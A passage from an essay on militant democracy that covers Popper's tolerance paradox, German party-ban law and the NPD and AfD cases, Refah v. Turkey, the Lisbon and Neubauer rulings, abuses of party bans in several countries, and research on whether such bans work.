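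The political theorists Carlo Invernizzi Accetti and Ian Zuckerman see a similar danger in militant democracy itself. They argue that somebody has to decide who the enemy is, and that the decision is arbitrary because no earlier rule can settle it. Croce finds both Loewenstein's and Schmitt's theories exclusionary, but denies that Loewenstein's rests on Schmitt's, because Loewenstein wanted to protect procedures and the division of powers. An argument isn't false because Schmitt made it first, but his theory does show that "core" can mean almost anything. Van den Bergh's core contains little besides the power to revise decisions, so the guardian has less room for arbitrary judgement, though the guardian still has to judge what a party intends.

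### Popper's footnote

The most quoted statement in the dispute comes from the philosopher Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). In a note to the seventh chapter, Popper wrote that a society that tolerates even the intolerant, and will not defend itself against them, will lose its tolerance altogether. He set this beside related puzzles, including one in which unlimited freedom leaves the bully free to enslave the meek. *Karl Popper on the Paradoxes of Tolerance and Democracy* reprints these puzzles. Open Inquiry's *The Limits of Toleration* describes a cartoon version of Popper's argument about tolerance that has spread on social media.

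People who quote the paradox often leave out the next sentence, where Popper calls it unwise to suppress intolerant philosophies as long as "we can counter them by rational argument" and public opinion keeps them in check. He still claimed a right to suppress them, by force if necessary, because their followers might refuse to argue and respond to arguments with "fists or pistols". Mounk, in *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant*, concludes that Popper did not advocate censorship, and *On the Paradox of Tolerance* says that the far left and the far right have both abused the passage.

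Read with its qualification, Popper's note is mostly about what van den Bergh considered the easy case. Kelsen also allowed the state to forbid violence. He and Popper would probably disagree about a movement that has stopped listening to argument but has not yet become violent. Popper's note offers little guidance on a party that debates its opponents civilly, wins an election and then abolishes elections.

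He also said that unlimited tolerance "must" destroy tolerance, which is too strong. Britain let Oswald Mosley's Blackshirts parade in uniform until a 1936 law banned it, and Loewenstein reported that no fascist won a seat in London's municipal elections the following March. The law was only a few months old, so it can hardly explain that result. Britain is therefore a counterexample to the "must", but it was lucky, and it would be rash to rely on such luck.

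### An enemy with members

All these writers saw the threat as an organised group that intended to abolish democracy. This was reasonable in the 1930s, since Joseph Goebbels had announced in 1928 that the Nazis were entering the Reichstag as enemies, to use democracy's own weapons against it. The remedies also depended on the threat being an organised group. A government can dissolve a party, confiscate its funds and ban its badge, and a court can read its programme for evidence of its intentions.

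The justifications depend to different degrees on someone being hostile to democracy. Loewenstein's analogy with war works only if there is an enemy, and Popper's right of suppression applies only to people who have given up on argument. Van den Bergh applied his reasoning only to parties, but it depends on how a decision affects all later decisions, and that effect would be the same if nobody had wanted it. Markovitch came close to saying this. The one lawful change he ruled out was one that would end the possibility of further change, whether people sought that result "consciously or not".

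## Constitutional law since 1949: banning parties and protecting future freedom

The West German constitution of 1949, the Basic Law, gave the state several of the measures Loewenstein had wanted, but its drafters did not trust a government to use them on its own. Under the Czechoslovak law he admired, the government dissolved a party and a court heard the appeal. The Basic Law instead lets only a new Federal Constitutional Court ban a party, and two-thirds of the judges on the case have to agree.

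### Articles 21, 18 and 79(3)

Article 21(2) covers parties whose aims, or whose supporters' conduct, show that they seek to weaken or abolish the "free democratic basic order" or to endanger the state's survival. If the Court finds this, it must dissolve the party, and it can confiscate the party's assets and forbid successor organisations. The Bundestag (the federal parliament), the Bundesrat (the chamber of the state governments) and the federal government may apply for a ban, as may a state government if the party is confined to that state. In practice the party's rivals run all of these bodies, but they decide only whether to bring a case. The Court decides the outcome, and until it has ruled, no authority may act against the party's existence.

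The Federal Constitutional Court first defined the free democratic basic order in 1952, with a list that included human rights, the separation of powers, independent courts and the right to form an opposition. Its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017*, on the far-right National Democratic Party (NPD), narrowed the definition to human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. The judges reasoned that people must be free to attack other parts of the constitution without risking a ban. The narrower definition still covers more than van den Bergh wanted to protect. For example, a government could give one ethnic group a lower legal status but keep holding elections, and a later majority could restore equality. A party that proposes such a status still attacks human dignity, and therefore the basic order.

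Under Article 18, individuals can forfeit certain rights, including free speech, teaching, assembly, association and property, if they abuse them to fight the free democratic basic order. The Bundestag, the federal government or a state government can apply for forfeiture, and the Court decides which rights the person loses and for how long. The article has had little practical effect. The Court has ruled on four applications, all against men of the far right, and rejected every one, largely because nobody had shown that the men were still a serious danger.

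The eternity clause, Article 79(3), limits parliament's power to amend the constitution. It bars amendments that affect the division of the country into states, the states' part in legislation, or the principles of Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. That list is exhaustive, as the Federal Constitutional Court (2024) noted in *The party Die Heimat (previously NPD) is excluded from state funding*, and an amendment that violates the clause is void however large the majority behind it. Enforcement falls to the Court rather than a special body. The federal government, a state government or a quarter of the Bundestag's members can ask the Court to review an amendment, and citizens can sometimes challenge one by complaining that it violates their own rights. The Court has never struck down an amendment under the clause, though a minority of judges wanted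 to in 1970 and 2004.

Schmitt's 1928 argument thus became law, with a written list in place of his loosely defined core. The eternity clause binds parliament, but lawyers disagree about whether it would also bind the German people if they used Article 146 to replace the Basic Law with a new, freely adopted constitution. The Court left the question open in 2017, but said that the possibility of a new constitution does not entitle any party to fight the present one in the meantime.

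The eternity clause also protects more than Article 21 does, so a party may campaign for some changes that parliament may not make by amendment. For example, a party may call for a king, because a constitutional monarchy can be a free democracy.

### How dangerous a party has to be

The Socialist Reich Party was an easy case. Former Nazis led it, and its deputy chairman, Otto Ernst Remer, had helped crush the plot against Hitler in July 1944. In 1951 it won 11 per cent of the vote in Lower Saxony. The Court concluded from the party's leaders, internal organisation and programme that it was essentially a revival of the Nazi party. In October 1952 the Court banned it, and its deputies lost their seats.

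The Court took almost five years to decide the Communist Party's case. The party had won 5.7 per cent of the vote in 1949 but only 2.2 per cent in 1953, which left it without seats in the Bundestag, and by the time the Court banned it in August 1956 it threatened no one's majority. Prosecutions of Communists followed. The judges required a party to take an actively combative and aggressive stance towards the existing order, not just to hold objectionable beliefs. But they held that a party could be unconstitutional even if, as far as anyone could judge, it had no prospect of achieving its aims in the foreseeable future. This standard is hard to reconcile with the existential threat condition, since banning a party that cannot win does not protect future elections.

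Sixty years later the Court changed its mind. It had stopped an earlier case against the NPD in 2003 because the state had informants in the party's leadership, which made it hard to tell whether statements used as evidence came from the party or the state. The Bundesrat applied for a ban again in 2013, after the authorities had withdrawn their informants from the party's executive. The judges examined the party's programme and found that the NPD wanted an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined people, with hardly any rights for everyone else. They had no doubt that this would abolish the free democratic basic order, and they found that the party was working systematically towards that goal.

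The Federal Constitutional Court still unanimously refused to ban the NPD because of the word "seek" in Article 21(2). It now read the word as requiring "specific and weighty indications" that a party might succeed, a requirement it called potentiality. To apply this test, the judges look at a party's membership, money, election results and alliances, and at how it uses whatever influence it has. The NPD had fewer than 6,000 members and had won 1.3 per cent of the vote in the 2013 federal election. It held about 350 of more than 200,000 local council seats, and no other party in a state parliament would work with it.

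A party can also meet the test outside elections, by using force or by creating an "atmosphere of fear" that keeps people out of politics, even if only in one region. The Bundesrat argued that the NPD dominated local life in certain places. The judges accepted this only for the tiny village of Jamel, which they regarded as a special case. They attributed about 20 violent offences in more than ten years to the party's members and adherents. Most were scuffles around political events, and the judges left them to the police and the criminal courts.

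Potentiality is still a low threshold, which a party meets once its success no longer looks entirely unlikely. The Court did not require a concrete danger, and it refused to make a ban wait until a party's success is probable, because the drafters had written Article 21 so that Germany could act earlier than it had against the Nazis. The judges also refused to consider whether a milder measure would be enough, because the text contained no alternative to a ban once its requirements were met. German law therefore now contains a version of the existential threat condition, but Article 21(2) contains nothing that matches the necessity condition.

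Molier and Rijpkema (2018) titled their case note on the result *Germany's New Militant Democracy Regime*. The new regime is fairer than the old one but harder to use. The Court will not ban a party while it is small enough to ban without much upset. Once the party has grown, a ban would deprive millions of voters of their choice, when many of them already distrust the institutions that would impose it.

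### Cutting off the money, and the dispute over the AfD

In 2017 parliament added a milder measure to the Basic Law. Under the new Article 21(3), the Court can exclude a party from state funding for six years if the party is "oriented towards" abolishing the free democratic basic order. The party must still do more than profess its aims, but it need not have any chance of success. The Bundestag, the Bundesrat and the federal government all applied for such an order against the NPD, which had renamed itself Die Heimat, and the Court granted it in January 2024. The order had little practical effect because the party had won 0.1 per cent of the vote in the 2021 federal election and had already lost its entitlement to state funding.

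The Federal Constitutional Court also had to decide whether the amendment itself breached the eternity clause, since equal chances for parties are part of democracy. It held that the clause guarantees equal chances only to parties that respect democracy's basic principles. This is logical enough, but it means that a party loses the guarantee as soon as the judges decide it does not respect those principles. The order also shows that whether potentiality is required depends on the severity of the sanction. For a lighter penalty, hostile aims and organised effort are enough.

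The potentiality requirement would hardly protect the Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), the right-wing party that came second in the 2025 federal election. In September 2026 it won 43.8 per cent of the vote in the eastern state of Saxony-Anhalt, according to Radio Hamburg's *Senator Grote unterstützt Prüfung von AfD-Verbotsverfahren*. Its opponents would have to prove that the party as a whole, and not just its more radical members, seeks to abolish the basic order. The domestic intelligence service classified the whole party as extremist in May 2025. In February 2026 an administrative court in Cologne largely granted the AfD's urgent application against the classification, and the main hearing is due to begin on 10 March 2027.

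German lawyers and politicians disagree about whether to seek a ban on the AfD. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil rights organisation, concluded in an opinion of about 1,500 pages that the party is unconstitutional (*Bundestagsabgeordnete drängen nach Gutachten auf AfD-Verbotsprüfung*, 2026). Hans-Jürgen Papier, a former president of the Constitutional Court, thinks that applying for a ban would be unwise and has no chance of success (n-tv, *Ex-Verfassungsgerichtspräsident fordert Ende der AfD-Verbotsdebatte*, 2026). The defence minister, Boris Pistorius, and the premier of Baden-Württemberg, Cem Özdemir, want proceedings to start but do not expect a ban on the entire party (n-tv, *Pistorius und Özdemir werben für AfD-Verbotsverfahren*, 2026). In a May 2026 poll, 47 per cent of respondents opposed a ban and 38 per cent supported one (cited in Correctiv, *Debatte um AfD-Verbot*).

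As of early December 2026, nobody entitled to apply has done so. The Social Democrats, Greens and the Left are pressing for at least a formal review, but they have no majority in the Bundestag without the Christian Democrats, who mostly want to wait for the Cologne court. The federal interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, told reporters the way to get rid of the AfD was to govern well, not to ban it. Knauth (2026), in *Hamburg: IMK ohne AfD-Beschluss*, reported on 4 December that the federal and state interior ministers had ended their meeting without agreeing on a next step.

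Germany's interior ministers and the Bundestag have taken smaller precautions than a ban. The AfD's candidate in Saxony-Anhalt is standing for election as state premier on 8 December, and the next interior ministers' meeting could include a colleague from his party. The Bayerische Staatszeitung reports that the ministers have replaced unanimity with a majority of 13 out of 16, so that no single minister can block a decision, and that the Bundestag has voted to allow limits on intelligence-sharing with individual states. Neither step restricts voters' choices. These measures do not show that a ban is unnecessary, but a court applying the necessity condition would have to ask how much protection such measures provide.

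### Refah and the meaning of "imminent"

Germany is also bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of association in Article 11. The European Court of Human Rights gave its fullest account of when a state may ban a party in *Refah Partisi v. Turkey* (2003). Refah, the Welfare Party, was an Islamist party that had come first in Turkey's 1995 election with about 22 per cent and had led a coalition government from June 1996 to June 1997. Turkey's constitutional court dissolved it in January 1998. Under the European court's test, a ban is lawful only if all of the following hold:

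1. The ban has a basis in law, clear enough for the party to foresee it.
2. It serves one of the aims that Article 11 lists, such as public safety or protecting other people's rights.
3. It answers a "pressing social need". Judges ask whether there is plausible evidence that the danger to democracy is sufficiently imminent, whether the acts and speeches relied on are really the party's own, and whether together they give a clear picture of a society incompatible with democracy.
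4. The consequences are proportionate to the danger.

A party may campaign to change even the constitutional structure of the state, as long as its methods are lawful and democratic and the change is compatible with basic democratic principles. The judges found that Refah's leaders had advocated separate legal systems for different religious communities and the introduction of sharia, and had left open the use of force. They attributed these statements to the party because it had not distanced itself from the people who made them. On proportionality, they noted that only five of the party's members of parliament lost their seats. The seventeen judges of the Grand Chamber unanimously upheld the ban, and their decision has attracted considerable criticism.

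The judges held that a state need not wait until a party has taken power and begun to dismantle democracy, because by then it may be too late. The state may step in earlier if national courts have established the danger after detailed scrutiny. The judges considered the danger from Refah imminent because the party had the opportunity to act. It had recently led a government, a poll had put it at 38 per cent, and when it was dissolved it had a real chance of returning to power without a coalition partner to restrain it. The test therefore depends on how close a party is to being able to act, and does not require proof of when it will.

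In 2017 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court maintained that its standard was at least as strict as that of the European Court of Human Rights. *Mixed Signals of Europeanization* argues that it is less strict, and on the wording this seems right, because a danger can be possible without being imminent. The German court replied that the European court had upheld bans on small Basque parties without measuring how large a threat they were. But those parties lost because they had supported terrorism, so their case is little guide to how likely a peaceful party must be to succeed before it can be banned. The German court's better argument is that the European court allows for national history, and Germany's history gives it a reason to act early. That argument would not apply to a danger that no country has yet experienced.

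### Powers a parliament may not give away

All these tests require an organisation with hostile aims. But the Federal Constitutional Court has twice protected people's future choices when nobody was attacking democracy, and these two rulings are the closest legal precedents for defending future self-government against a danger that is not a party.

In the Lisbon judgment of June 2009, the Court examined the Treaty of Lisbon, which gave the European Union wider powers. Several members of parliament and other citizens complained that the treaty took too much power from the Bundestag. The judges heard the complaint even though an elected parliament had approved the treaty by far more than two-thirds and the Union is an association of democracies. They relied on Article 38, which gives Germans the right to elect the Bundestag, and reasoned that this right would be empty if the elected parliament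 had nothing important left to decide. A citizen can therefore go to court over the loss of parliament's powers as an injury to his own vote.

The next step relied on the eternity clause, Article 79(3), which protects democracy even from constitutional amendment. Because of it, no majority in parliament may transfer so much power that German voters can no longer shape their own conditions of life. The Court named areas in which voters must still have enough left to decide: criminal law, the police and the army, basic decisions on taxes and spending, social policy, and matters such as education, family law and religion. Parliament also may not let the European Union determine the extent of the Union's own powers, since one such vote could lead to any number of later transfers that no German parliament had approved. The Germans could still dissolve their state into a European one, but only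 by adopting a new constitution themselves.

The judges upheld the treaty. It left the member states to decide which powers the Union has and gave each of them a right to leave, which the judges considered important because it kept the transfer of powers revocable. They rejected the accompanying German statute, which would have let the government agree to certain extensions of the Union's powers, or to majority voting in place of a national veto, without a proper vote in parliament. The Bundestag passed a stricter law within three months.

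This reasoning closely resembles the example of the rowing club that hands its affairs to a capable treasurer. The Court asked whether the people could still take their powers back and whether their representatives approved each further step. It did not object to delegation or ask whether the Union would govern well. One weakness is the list of protected areas, which reflects what European states have traditionally done for themselves more than the text of the Basic Law. Many democracies share powers over several of these areas and still govern themselves. It is also uncomfortable that judges overrode an elected parliament to protect parliament's power, although they blocked only an arrangement that would have given parliament less say.

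From 2011 the Court applied the same reasoning to the euro rescue funds. It accepted very large German guarantees, but held that the Bundestag may not make commitments so large, or so far beyond its control, that later parliaments could no longer make real budget decisions of their own. Jefferson had similarly wanted the French constitution to protect later generations from debts.

### Using up the freedom of later years

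The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* refers back to those budget cases. It is better known as Neubauer, after the climate activist Luisa Neubauer, one of the complainants. The others included children, residents of German islands, and fifteen people from Bangladesh and Nepal. The complainants challenged a 2019 statute that required Germany to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 55 per cent from the 1990 level by 2030, but specified very little for the years between then and 2050, when emissions were to reach net zero.

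The successful argument was about liberty. Article 20a of the Basic Law obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, partly for future generations, and parliament had specified this duty by aiming to keep warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere, and nobody can yet remove it on a large scale. Any temperature limit therefore corresponds to a fixed total of emissions, and the more people emit today, the less they can emit later. Almost everything people do, from heating a house to running a factory, still causes some emissions, so as the total runs out, the constitution will require the state to restrict these activities more and more severely. A statute that allows generous emissions before 2030 therefore already restricts freedom after 2030, and the state has to justify that restriction now, while it can still change course.

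How severe those restrictions would be depends on how much carbon dioxide Germany could still emit. The German Advisory Council on the Environment, a panel of experts, had put this at 6.7 gigatonnes from 2020 onwards. It started from the worldwide emissions that would give a two-in-three chance of keeping warming to 1.75°C, took Germany's share by population, about 1.1 per cent, and subtracted what the country had emitted since the Paris climate agreement. (One group of complainants, who wanted to hold warming to 1.5°C, put the figure at 3.465 gigatonnes.) The emissions that the statute allowed up to 2030 would leave less than one of the 6.7 gigatonnes. At the rate permitted for 2030, that remainder would last about two years, after which Germany would have to stop emitting almost at once or exceed its limit.

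The judges could not conclude from this that parliament had violated Article 20a by allowing too many emissions. The worldwide figure was only an estimate, and dividing it by population is only one way to share it out. Parliament still had to prepare despite this uncertainty, because the Federal Constitutional Court held that the legislature must take sufficiently reliable signs of serious or irreversible harm into account. One generation may not use up most of the budget while bearing little of the burden and leave the next to make sudden, drastic cuts. Parliament therefore had to set out a path for reducing emissions after 2030, early enough for people to develop alternatives, and the judges gave it until the end of 2022 to do so.

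Much of this also applies to other irreversible decisions. The Court recognised a present injury to the complainants' freedom even though nobody intended to harm them, the danger lay decades ahead, and the evidence was a range of estimates. But the freedom at issue was mostly the freedom to drive, heat, travel and manufacture. People under strict carbon rules can still hold elections and vote on how to share the burden, so Neubauer protects future freedom but barely addresses self-government. The Lisbon judgment does protect self-government, but it deals with powers that a parliament deliberately transfers. No German ruling holds that the state must prevent an unintended and irreversible loss of the people's power to decide.

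The order was also narrower than its reputation. It prohibited nothing, and the 2019 statute stayed in force, including the target for 2030. The judges set no binding carbon budget. They found no breach of the state's duty to protect life and health, and they rejected the claims of the complainants in Bangladesh and Nepal, who would never live under Germany's later restrictions. They also held that two environmental associations could not sue as "advocates of nature". The Court did not give rights to people who do not yet exist. The state has a duty towards future generations, but the rights belonged to living complainants young enough to expect to be alive after 2030. Buser (2021), in *Of Carbon Budgets, Factual Uncertainties and Intergenerational Equity*, finds the operative part of the decision rather limited compared with the reasoning, and attributes this to uncertainty about how much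 Germany may still emit.

Within months, parliament raised the 2030 target to 65 per cent and brought net zero forward to 2045. A later government reversed parts of the amended law. International IDEA's *Neubauer et al. v Germany (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021)* records a new lawsuit by Greenpeace, the environmental group Germanwatch and 55,000 citizens, who argue that German policy no longer meets the standard the judges set. The eternity clause does not list Article 20a either, so two-thirds of both the Bundestag and the Bundesrat could repeal the duty that most of the reasoning depends on.

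## How the defence of democracy has been abused

Germany's eternity clause prevents any majority from removing the constitution's protection of human dignity. The United States Constitution of 1787 gave the slave trade the same kind of protection for twenty years. Delegates from South Carolina and Georgia told the constitutional convention that their states would not join a union that could stop them importing slaves, and the convention gave way. Congress could not prohibit the trade before 1808, and Article V ruled out any amendment that would let it act sooner. Madison objected that twenty years was long enough to do all the harm anyone could fear. South Carolina, which had suspended its own slave imports, allowed them again at the end of 1803 and took in tens of thousands of captives before the deadline. Congress banned the trade from the first day the Constitution allowed.

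The danger that led to the clause was real, since the union might have failed without it. But the enslaved people harmed by the compromise had no say in it, and no later collective decision depended on the slave trade continuing.

In early 1861 Congress went further. Seven slave states had seceded and most of their members of Congress had gone home. Those who remained hoped to stop other states from following. They proposed the Corwin Amendment by a two-thirds vote in each house. It would have barred any future amendment giving Congress power to interfere with slavery inside a state, and it had no end date. Abraham Lincoln said in his inaugural address that he had no objection to making such a guarantee "express and irrevocable". Only a handful of states ratified it before the war made it irrelevant, and in 1865 the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery instead. Even if enough states had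 ratified it, abolitionists might still have been able to end slavery lawfully, because the text did not forbid its own repeal. They could have tried to repeal it with one amendment and abolish slavery with the next, if the courts allowed it.

### Detention in the Americas

In February 1942 President Roosevelt authorised the army to remove people from the Pacific coast, on the ground that some of them might spy or commit sabotage. The army moved about 120,000 people of Japanese descent into camps without charge. Roughly two-thirds were American citizens. The Supreme Court deferred to the military's judgement in 1944. Congress apologised in 1988 and paid each survivor $20,000.

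The United States also pressed Latin American governments to arrest people of German, Japanese and Italian descent, and took more than 6,000 of them to camps on its own territory. Some were Jewish refugees from the Nazis. American officials confiscated the passports of Japanese Peruvians on the way, then tried to deport them after the war for having entered the country without papers.

e-flux Conversations' *Trump and the History of "Militant Democracy" in the US* summarises an essay by the historian Udi Greenberg, who argues that militant democracy influenced the government behind both programmes. For Japanese Americans the connection seems loose, because racial hostility and fear of invasion explain the policy without any help from constitutional theory. In Latin America it is closer, because Loewenstein took part. From 1942 to 1944 he was a special assistant to the US attorney general,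 and he worked with an inter-American committee in Montevideo that recommended detaining Axis nationals whom governments thought dangerous, or sending them to another republic. He had justified emergency restrictions in the 1930s by comparing fascism to a foreign enemy. In a real war, governments used much the same reasoning to lock people up for their ancestry, which is poor evidence of what anyone intends to do.

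### West Germany after the Communist ban

When Germany's Federal Constitutional Court banned the Communist Party in 1956, it also outlawed any organisation that replaced it. A Communist voters' association formed to contest a state election in 1958. Courts punished its members for creating a replacement, and the Constitutional Court rejected their complaint. The Bundestag's research service reproduces the test for identifying a replacement in *Nachfolgeorganisationen von SRP und KPD nach den Verbotsurteilen des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2013). The test covered a group's aims and methods, the people it appealed to, its supporters' political attitudes and its founders' apparent intentions, so the ban on one party came close to banning a political position.

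The lawyer Rolf Gössner estimates that about 200,000 people were investigated between 1951 and 1968, with about 10,000 convictions. People came under suspicion for receiving post from East Germany or standing as Communist candidates, and an investigation alone could lead to months in solitary confinement or the loss of a job. His figures start five years before the ban, so they cover the whole campaign against communism, much of which relied on a 1951 criminal statute.

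Not all of this was persecution. In *Staatsschutz im Ost-West-Konflikt*, Kißener and Roth (2025) find that over three-quarters of the state-security cases they examined at the Federal Court of Justice concerned intelligence work, which any democracy would punish. They class more than 90 per cent of the accused as "communist offenders", meaning people suspected of acting for socialist states, though fewer than a third believed in the ideology and most had acted for money, under pressure or for some other reason. Some of those convicted had already been persecuted by the Nazis for their communism. Kißener and Roth also report that only about one state-security investigation in twenty ended in a conviction, and the investigations that did not are the hardest to defend.

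On 28 January 1972, Chancellor Willy Brandt and the heads of the state governments resolved to keep people who engaged in anti-constitutional activities out of public service. The German Historical Institute's *The West German States Declare Radicals Unfit for Public Service* attributes the decision to alarm at terrorist attacks. The historian Dominik Rigoll describes a broader purpose. In a 1971 internal report, the head of Hamburg's intelligence office wrote that the measure did not need to catch every radical, because its effect would come from the signal it sent to anyone drawn to communism who wanted a government job.

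The resolution did not define "anti-constitutional", and in practice what counted depended on the intelligence service's files. According to Rigoll, the authorities made 3.5 million routine checks on applicants, and the service passed on findings in about 35,000 cases. Between 1,000 and 2,000 people lost their jobs or never got one. The Left party cited more detailed figures that an earlier government had given the International Labour Organization: 11,000 proceedings, 2,200 disciplinary cases, 1,250 rejected applicants and 265 dismissals. The Bundesregierung's *Aufarbeitung und Entschädigung für erlittenes Unrecht durch den sogenannten Radikalenerlass*, a 2022 reply to the party's questions, reproduces these figures. The government added that the federal administration had kept no statistics of its own.

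The checks first affected members of a new Communist party, then more and more people from the wider New Left. Right-wing radicals, who in 1971 still outnumbered left-wing ones in public service, mostly kept their jobs. Brandt called the policy a mistake in 1976. States where his party governed ended the routine checks in 1979, and Bavaria ended them at the end of 1991. In 1995 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Germany had violated a dismissed teacher's freedom of expression and association. As of 2022 the federal government planned no compensation scheme.

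### Turkey's parties and a headscarf amendment

*Prescribing Democracy?* (Casal Bértoa and Bourne, 2015) lists 18 parties banned in Turkey between 1983 and 2009, far more than in any other European country. Most were tiny, and several never fought an election. Prosecutors usually alleged a threat to secularism or to the country's unity, and the Constitutional Court decided the cases. It banned Kurdish parties in 1993, 1994, 2003 and 2009. After it closed Refah in 1998, Refah's leaders founded the Virtue Party, which the court closed in 2001. Most of Virtue's politicians then formed the Justice and Development Party (AKP), which won the 2002 election and has governed ever since.

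In February 2008 Turkey's parliament voted by 411 to 103 to amend the constitution so that women could wear headscarves at university. The opposition went to the Constitutional Court, which annulled the amendment in June by nine votes to two. The constitution makes the secular character of the republic unamendable, but it allows the court to review amendments only for procedural faults, such as too few votes. The judges reasoned that parliament has no power even to propose an amendment that affects an unamendable article, so proposing one is itself a procedural fault. That reasoning removes the limit on the court's power, because the judges can treat any objection to an amendment's content as an objection to its procedure. The amendment was also a poor candidate for an existential threat, since a later parliament could have reversed it.

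The following month six of the eleven judges voted to close the AKP, one short of the number required, and the court halved the party's state funding instead. O'Donohue and Tecimer conclude in *Why Party Bans Often Don't Work* (2024) that the attempt backfired, and they think targeted legal measures might protect democracy better than sweeping bans. In 2010 voters approved a government plan to enlarge the court and change how its members were chosen. The AKP later weakened the courts and jailed opponents, so the judges' suspicions had some basis. But the judges had treated headscarves as a danger to the republic, which gave the government a respectable reason to remake the court.

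### Honduras, Thailand and Bangladesh

Honduras's 1982 constitution limited presidents to one term to keep them from becoming dictators. The limit could not be amended, and anyone who proposed changing it would lose public office for ten years. In 2009 President Manuel Zelaya tried to poll voters on holding a constitutional convention. His opponents called the poll a scheme to keep himself in power, and the army flew him out of the country.

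Six years later, at the request of a former president and a group of legislators, the constitutional chamber of the Supreme Court removed the limit, holding that it violated the rights to free expression and to stand for office. The president who benefited, Juan Orlando Hernández, had led Congress in December 2012 when it dismissed four of the chamber's five judges. He won a second term in 2017, in an election so irregular that the head of the Organization of American States called for a new one. More than twenty people died in the protests. The judges had a point about free expression, since a rule that punishes people for proposing its repeal is hard to reconcile with democracy, but they could have struck down the punishment and kept the term limit.

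In Thailand, Move Forward won the most seats in the May 2023 election, partly by promising to soften the law that punishes insults to the king with up to fifteen years in prison. Senators appointed under the former junta kept its leader from becoming prime minister. The Constitutional Court then ruled that campaigning to change the law was an attempt to overthrow the democratic system with the king as head of state. The constitution names monarchy and democracy in a single phrase, which let the court treat a proposal about the monarchy as an attack on democracy. In August 2024 the court dissolved the party and barred eleven of its executives from politics for ten years. The party's remaining members of parliament regrouped under a new name within two days. The *List of banned political parties* records that Thai judges had already dissolved other successful parties in 2007, 2008 and 2020.

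Bangladesh's Awami League has both imposed a party ban and been subject to one. The Business Standard's *Why banning political parties is never a good idea* recounts how, four days before an uprising toppled the League's government in August 2024, that government banned its old enemy, the Islamist party Jamaat-e-Islami. The interim government that followed lifted the ban. In May 2025 it amended the anti-terrorism act, which the League had passed in 2009, and used it to prohibit all the League's activities, citing national security and the safety of witnesses in the trials of the party's leaders. The League could not contest the February 2026 election. The accusations were grave, since the United Nations human rights office estimated that as many as 1,400 people had died in the crackdown on the uprising. But courts can try those responsible without removing one of the country's two largest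 parties from the ballot, and the ban has no fixed end date because it lasts until the trials end.

### Romania's annulled election

People who agree about most of these cases disagree about Romania. Călin Georgescu, a nationalist sympathetic to Russia who had barely registered in opinion polls, came first in the opening round of the November 2024 presidential election with 23 per cent of the vote. The president then released intelligence reports describing a coordinated campaign for him on TikTok, although Georgescu had declared no campaign spending. On 6 December, two days before the runoff, the Constitutional Court annulled the election. In March 2025 the electoral bureau barred Georgescu from the rerun, and the court upheld its decision.

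Defenders of the annulment say that hidden money and manipulated recommendations distorted the vote, and that the judges ordered a fresh election instead of picking a winner. Another nationalist, George Simion, ran with Georgescu's backing in May 2025, so voters could still choose a candidate with similar politics. He won the first round with 41 per cent and lost the runoff.

Critics point out that the judges had confirmed the first-round result only four days before they annulled it, and had relied on intelligence summaries that Georgescu had no chance to contest. Investigative journalists reported that the National Liberals, a governing party, had paid for part of the TikTok campaign. Bojan Bugaric writes in *Defending Democracy Against Itself* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that many people found the reasons for barring Georgescu unconvincing and worried that the court had exceeded its legal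 mandate. Annulling the vote seems easier to defend than barring Georgescu, because it let voters choose again, whereas barring him removed the candidate who had received the most votes.

### Whether party bans work

Supporters of bans might accept all this in order to keep democracy alive, but it is surprisingly hard to find out whether bans do that. In *Militant Democracy, Populism, Illiberalism*, Bourne and Rijpkema (2022) describe the two familiar predictions, that a ban will radicalise a party's followers or that other parties will learn from it where the limits are. They observe that researchers have done fairly little work on either.

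*The After Party*, by Kao and Weigand, is the widest study and covers 1,357 party bans in 120 countries since 1900. It compares votes for the banned party's faction (parties with a similar outlook) before and after each ban, controlling for fixed differences between countries and for changes common to all of them. In mature democracies, a ban had no effect on the faction's vote, while autocrats diverted about half of it. Banned factions also became more likely to be in government, because voters moved to similar parties and other parties shifted their platforms to attract those voters.

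The method assumes that the faction would have followed the general trend without a ban, but governments have more reason to ban a party that is growing. If a ban stopped a party's rise, the vote might look unchanged, making the ban seem useless. A global count also combines different kinds of bans. Kouba notes in *The Consequences of Proscribing Political Parties in Latin America since 1990* that Latin American countries have banned hundreds of parties since 1990, a practice quite unlike Europe's.

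It is also unclear what it means for a ban to fail. After the Socialist Reich Party's ban in 1952, other right-wing parties competed for its 366,790 voters, adopted some of its positions and recruited some of its officials, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. One of these parties, the German Party, supplied Lower Saxony's premier in 1955. Kao and Weigand treat this as an unintended consequence. Loewenstein would probably have been satisfied, because the voters now supported parties that accepted elections.

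The Basque Country allows a finer comparison, between municipalities. Spain banned Batasuna, the political wing of the armed group ETA, from local elections in every Basque municipality in 2003 and in only some of them in 2007. It let Batasuna's successors stand again in 2011. *Party Bans* (Arenas, 2021) found that the party did worse where the ban had lasted longer, apparently because its voters got to know other parties. However, the courts did not choose those municipalities at random, and ETA's violence made Batasuna an unusual case. Arenas also concludes that governments could use bans to weaken their challengers.

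Banning a sizeable party can change who governs. Casal Bértoa and Bourne report that when courts excluded the radical nationalist lists from the 2009 Basque election, spoiled ballots rose from 0.3 to 8.8 per cent, and the Socialists formed a government with conservative support. Three years later the radical nationalists returned in a coalition that won 25 per cent, and the moderate nationalists took office again. Banning small parties upsets the fewest voters, but Casal Bértoa and Bourne find that it makes almost no difference to a party system.

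There is evidence that Germany's 1972 resolution caused a backlash. *The Consequences of Punishing Political Ideologies in Democracies* combines a new dataset of people excluded from public jobs with surveys and election returns. Protests were more likely in counties where the authorities had imposed such bans, and the Greens later won a larger share of the vote there. However, the places with many bans may have been more rebellious to begin with. The Greens were also no danger to democracy, though they were unwelcome competition for the parties behind the policy.

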